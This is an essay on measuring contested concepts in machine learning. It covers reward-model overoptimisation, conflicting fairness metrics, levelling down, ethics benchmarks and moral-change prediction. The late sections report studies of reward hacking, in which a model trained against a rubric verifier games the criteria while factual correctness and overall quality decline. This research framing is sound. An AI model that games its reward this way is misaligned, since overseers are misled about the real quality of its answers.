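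In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense of human judges by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) in their place. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth. They used the scores to choose between answers in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those choices. Finally, they optimised a language model against each smaller model and checked the results with the gold model.

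They did this in two ways. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. In best-of-n sampling, the language model stays the same but writes n answers, and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. Under both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where R is the change in the gold score and d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones. (It is the square root of a statistical distance called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could take more optimisation. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data with n up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully with n up to 60,000.

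They think extremal failure causes most of the decline. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the small model's training data, so it keeps rewarding length even when it no longer helps. They didn't expect adversarial failure, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy, and they warned that the formulas might not hold for models that were. Their language models belonged to the GPT-3 series, so the exact curves are now mainly of historical interest, but the general shape has held up better. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes their study as its closest empirical precedent, and notes that other researchers have since found the same rise and fall in methods that use no reward model.

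Gao and colleagues also acknowledge a second gap, between the labels people give and what those people want, which they leave out of their experiment. That was reasonable for studying how a small model departs from a large one, but for a contested concept most of the problem lies in this second gap.

### Two gold models

Suppose a language model advises schools on how to teach disabled pupils. Defenders of placement and defenders of participation each train a gold model on their own judgments of its advice. Suppose also that the formula for best-of-n sampling holds for both gold models, with β equal to 0.2 for both, and α equal to 1 for placement and 0.6 for participation.

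| Answers to choose from (approximate) | d | Placement gold score | Participation gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.45 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 200 billion | 5 | 0 | −2.00 |

Defenders of participation will want to stop at about 25 answers, and defenders of placement at about 1,400. Between those points, the two sides disagree about whether the advice is getting better. A researcher with only one of the gold models would get a smooth curve with a clear peak, and would see nothing in the data to suggest that the other side would put the peak somewhere else. The advice fails on every conception only beyond 200 billion answers, which is more than anyone will generate.

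The experiment can show that a system has been trained too long, judged by a stated standard. But averaging the gold scores into a shared standard would require weighting them, and the parties disagree about how much weight each score should get.

### Fairness as a contested construct

Computer scientists have produced many formulas for fairness, and their disputes over these formulas show the same difficulty in real systems. They often confuse disputes about measurement with disputes about the concept itself. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) separates the two, much as Adcock and Collier do.

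American health programmes used models to find the patients who most needed extra care, and many of these models predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for need. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied one such model and found that only 18 per cent of the patients it selected were Black. Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less than equally ill white patients. The researchers did not need to define justice to discover this, because health records showed that patients with equal predicted costs were not equally healthy.

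Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an essentially contested construct. They argue that debates over fairness formulas are disagreements about values, even though they look like technical disagreements about how to measure one thing. Presenting these debates as mathematics makes them harder for the people the systems affect to follow. Some traditions in measurement theory require people to agree on a single understanding of a concept before validating a measure of it. Jacobs and Wallach think this is impractical for a concept like fairness, and ask designers only to state which understanding they have adopted.

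COMPAS is a program that scores defendants in American courts from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the journalist Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica showed that it wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly scored white defendants as low risk more often than Black defendants. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that Black and white defendants scored as high risk were equally likely to reoffend. Both claims can be true, because ProPublica wanted the groups to have equal error rates, while Northpointe wanted a given score to correspond to the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups, which statisticians call calibration.

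### Why the two standards conflict

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants each. Police will later rearrest 400 people in the first group and 200 in the second, giving base rates of 40 and 20 per cent. A program scores everyone as high or low risk. Its scores are calibrated, meaning that in both groups police later rearrest 60 per cent of high scorers and 10 per cent of low scorers.

| | First group | Second group |
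|---|---|---|
| High score, rearrested | 360 | 120 |
| High score, not rearrested | 240 | 80 |
| Low score, rearrested | 40 | 80 |
| Low score, not rearrested | 360 | 720 |
| Share of those not rearrested who had a high score | 240 of 600 = 40% | 80 of 800 = 10% |
| Share of those rearrested who had a low score | 40 of 400 = 10% | 80 of 200 = 40% |

A harmless person in the first group is four times as likely to get a high score as a harmless person in the second. Suppose the designers fix this by making both error rates 20 per cent in both groups. In the first group, 320 of the 400 people who will be rearrested and 120 of the other 600 then have a high score, so a high score means a 73 per cent chance of rearrest (320 out of 440). In the second group, the figures are 160 of 200 and 160 of 800, so a high score means a 50 per cent chance. A judge would therefore have to know a defendant's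 group to interpret his score.

The conflict doesn't depend on these particular numbers. By Bayes' theorem, for each group,

odds of rearrest given a high score = odds of rearrest in the group × (share of the rearrested with a high score ÷ share of the others with a high score)

Equal error rates make the fraction in brackets the same for both groups, so if the base rates differ, the odds on the left must differ. In the example, the odds are 2/3 × 4 = 8/3 for the first group and 1/4 × 4 = 1 for the second. A useful score can meet both standards only if the base rates are equal or the score never makes a mistake.

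*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) considers another standard, statistical parity, which requires the average score to be the same in every group. When base rates differ, statistical parity is inconsistent with calibration, since calibrated scores must average 0.4 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. It is also inconsistent with the paper's version of equal error rates, which requires the groups to have the same average score among people who reoffend and the same average among people who don't.

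So a developer who optimises one of these indicators will often make the system less fair by another, and more data on outcomes cannot show which one is the right measure of fairness. The outcomes are also open to dispute. COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the base rates partly reflect policing, and even a score perfectly calibrated to arrests will misstate the risk that people commit new crimes.

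A developer can also satisfy a standard in a way that its supporters would reject. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes a lender in a city where Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default at similar rates, but Black applicants live in neighbourhoods with more defaults. If the lender scores people by neighbourhood alone, its scores are calibrated, but it refuses reliable Black applicants because of where they live. People who value calibration because they think a score should mean the same for everyone can object to this lender without adopting ProPublica's standard.

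### Equality by making people worse off

Most of these standards compare groups, which can be made equal either by improving results for the worse-off group or by worsening them for the better-off one. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) examines the second, less attractive way, which philosophers call levelling down. Its example is a hypothetical system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones.

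Suppose that, among 1,000 white and 1,000 Black patients who will develop cancer, a system identifies 800 of the white patients and 600 of the Black patients. Its designers make it more cautious with Black patients when it is uncertain, and it now identifies 700 of them. Going further would cause too many false alarms. The designers can still close the remaining gap by relabelling 100 of the identified white patients as low risk. The system then identifies 700 patients in each group, but 100 white patients will learn of their cancer later than necessary, and no Black patient is better off.

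Developers usually look for the most accurate model whose gap between groups is small enough. The way to close the gap with the least loss of accuracy is to change the labels of the people about whom the system is least confident, and both groups include such people. The search therefore tends to raise the rate for the worse-off group and lower it for the better-off group at the same time, even if nobody intends it to. Mittelstadt and colleagues regard this as another case of Goodhart's law. A gap between groups is a useful warning sign, but it becomes dangerous when developers use it to choose which model to deploy.

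Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the example code from two popular fairness toolkits, FairLearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Parity came from gains for the worse-off group and losses for the better-off group. They recognise that these runs don't show whether the losses were avoidable. The starkest result they report comes from Dominik Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods in computer vision narrowed the gap between groups but lowered the average detection rate for every group. Such losses are easy to miss because researchers tend to publish only the size of the gap.

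This is a failure for anyone who cares about total welfare, gives priority to the worst off, or wants everybody to reach an adequate minimum. But a strict egalitarian holds that equality is good in itself. On that view, even abolishing public housing, so that nobody has any, improves things in one respect. At least one group in machine learning, Matthias Kuppler and colleagues, has defended this view. They thought that nobody could adequately justify an unequal distribution of prediction errors.

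This dissent is narrower than it looks, because a result can be better in one respect without being better overall, and most egalitarians also care how well people's lives go. Only someone who values nothing except equality has to welcome the relabelling of the white patients. Even she might object that equal detection rates are the wrong kind of equality, because Black patients could still die sooner if they wait longer for treatment. If she thinks equal detection is all that fairness requires, her conception is identical to the indicator, like the conception of inclusion that gave placement all the weight. It would be unfair to exclude her conception for that reason alone, since nobody invented strict egalitarianism to protect a fairness metric. Levelling down therefore fails on every conception that gives enough weight to the people it harms.

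The effects of closing a gap by withdrawing a benefit from everyone also depend on who does it and why. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. When opponents sued to stop Benton County, Oregon, from extending marriage to same-sex couples, the county suspended marriage licences for everyone until the courts had resolved the question. The gap in access fell to zero in both places. Jackson was refusing to share its pools with Black residents. In Benton County, according to the legal scholar Deborah Brake, gay and lesbian residents saw the suspension as a stand against their unequal status.

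Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace the gap with a floor, a minimum rate that a system must reach for every group. With a floor of 70 per cent, the cancer system would pass after the first step, and its designers would have no reason to take the second. This removes the incentive to harm anyone to improve the indicator. But a floor also relies on a particular conception of fairness, and someone who thinks the remaining 10-point gap is unjust will say that the floor hides it.

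### Can anyone benchmark ethics?

In machine learning, a benchmark is a set of test cases and a rule for scoring a system's answers. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that no benchmark for ethics is possible. If they are right, a developer cannot avoid choosing a formula by testing a system's moral judgment directly.

LaCroix and Luccioni discuss the Moral Machine, an online game that asked people whether a self-driving car in an unavoidable accident should spare passengers or pedestrians, the young or the old, the many or the few. A benchmark could score a car's software by how often it matches the average answer. They object that this would measure agreement with the people who happened to play, and what those people say a car should do isn't necessarily what it ought to do. They add that philosophers devise moral dilemmas to bring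 out conflicts between principles, so a dilemma can serve its purpose without having an agreed answer, which makes it poorly suited to a benchmark.

LaCroix and Luccioni's broader argument is that a benchmark needs ground truth, and that experts dispute whether ethics has any. They cite Gallie and call ethics an essentially contested concept. Some philosophers think that moral claims state facts, while others think that they express attitudes or are all false. The argument shows that the designers of a moral benchmark assume, without defending it, that ethics has ground truth. It doesn't show that the assumption is false, so it doesn't prove that such a benchmark is impossible.

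They therefore add an argument meant to hold even if there are moral facts. Situations vary without limit, and many are rare, so no set of cases can cover them all. A chess program that meets an unfamiliar position can only lose a game, whereas a system that makes decisions about people may do serious harm. That is true, but it applies to any test of a dangerous machine. A brake test can find bad brakes without covering every road. The argument gives a good reason not to certify a system as ethical merely because it scored well, but their conclusion is stronger than that.

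A benchmark could survive both arguments if it contained only cases on which the parties to moral disputes already agree, such as whether to help someone blackmail a colleague. It would need no theory of moral facts, but, as with the agreed cases of inclusion, passing it would show much less than failing it. For disputed cases, LaCroix and Luccioni sensibly propose that researchers speak of values instead of ethics, because it is then natural to ask whose values a system matches.

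### Moral change as something to predict

Agreement among people alive today is also a flawed indicator because they may all be wrong. A benchmark of agreed cases compiled in 1700 might have labelled slavery acceptable. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worry that language models trained on present-day judgments will reinforce present-day errors. They want systems to learn how moral views have changed and to anticipate how those views will change in future.

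They collected 38 gigabytes of text from the 13th to the 21st century and trained two language models for each of the nine centuries to stand in for the people of that time. They asked the models 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas, principles and worldviews, and summarised each model's answers as a list of 19 numbers. They compared two models by the angle between their lists, treated as vectors, so models with similar patterns of answers count as close.

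The project sets three tasks. In the first, a system sees evidence of changing values century by century and has to track them. In the second, it has to approximate the values of later centuries before it has seen them, and centuries further ahead count more towards its score. In the third, the researchers train the model of each period partly on the system's output, so the system also influences the simulated people. They then check whether this influence moved the simulated people towards or away from the actual course of history.

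Qiu and colleagues call the historical models "ground truth", and the models are a reasonable attempt at a record of what people wrote. But the last two tasks use closeness to later centuries as a "measure of progress", which makes later values better by definition. In the project's data, religion became more prominent up to the 16th century and much less prominent after the 17th. An atheist and a believer could both accept that finding but disagree about which change was progress. The scoring also can't distinguish changes people made for good reasons from definitional drift. If a century of misleading statistics had narrowed everyone's idea of equality, a system that predicted the narrower idea would score highly.

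The record is partial because the texts are overwhelmingly in English and, for most of the period, few people could publish anything. The researchers also built every historical model by further training Llama 3, a modern language model, so the 13th-century model may still reflect some 21st-century opinions.

The third task may be the most useful for studying contested concepts because it shows what happens without the intervention, which studies of the Millennium goals could not. If simulated people change their view of equality only when the system talks to them, the system probably caused the change.

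### Rubrics and judges without gold labels

Developers increasingly train language models on tasks with no answer key, such as giving medical advice. One method is to write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have another model, the verifier, check whether each answer meets them. The share of criteria met becomes the reward. The criteria serve as indicators of a good answer, and the model being trained gets no reward for qualities they omit.

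Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model against one verifier and evaluated its answers with a panel of three strong models from different developers, so that no single judge would decide the result. They looked for two faults. A verifier can give credit for a criterion that the stronger judges mark as unmet, or it can apply the rubric correctly when the rubric itself is a poor guide.

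Stronger verifiers reduced the first fault but didn't fix the second. Judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but preferred the model from before training when they judged the answers as a whole without it. The gains were mostly in completeness and in criteria that an answer meets by including something. Factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality declined. This roughly matches the theorem about omitted features, although in a real model nothing fell to its minimum.

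The reference here is the opinion of three models. That may be good enough for factual correctness, because people can check facts and almost nobody thinks errors improve an answer. It is much less satisfactory if the rubric is about dignity or inclusion. Without a rubric, the models' judgments still depend on a conception of a good answer, acquired in training, that nobody has written down. Models from different families may also have been trained on much the same text, so their agreement could reflect a shared bias.

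Other researchers looked for ways to limit or detect the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes removing a random part of the rubric at every training step, so that the model can't rely on a template that satisfies a fixed list. This should make any one criterion harder to exploit, but the model still gets no reward for considerations that were never in the rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed in which researchers plant a bias in the verifier and see how the trained model exploits it. They know the right answer because they planted the fault, much as Gao and colleagues knew the gold score because they had chosen it. The method works for faults that everyone regards as faults, such as rewarding an answer for praising itself, but to plant a bias in a verifier of fairness, researchers would first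 have to decide what an unbiased one looks like.

Language models that act as judges need testing too. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's tests of validity to them. In the usual, simpler check, several people rate each answer, researchers combine the ratings into one "gold label", and a judge passes if it agrees with most of the labels. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) argues that when raters disagree on principle, many answers may have no correct label. In its experiments, the usual methods could select a judge that performed up to 34 per cent worse than the one alternative methods selected.

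An invented example shows how this can happen. Ten people rate two answers for whether they demean disabled people. Six say the first answer does and four say it doesn't, while all ten say the second does. By majority vote, the gold label for both answers is "demeaning". One judge model labels only the second answer demeaning, and another labels only the first. Each matches one of the two gold labels, so the usual check ranks them equally. But the first judge agrees with 14 of the 20 individual ratings and the second with only 6.

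Counting individual ratings identifies the worse judge here without deciding who was right about the first answer, but it still gives every rater the same weight. If the six who found that answer demeaning were the only disabled people in the room, a developer might reasonably trust them over the other four. The developer would then be choosing whose conception of demeaning language the model should learn.
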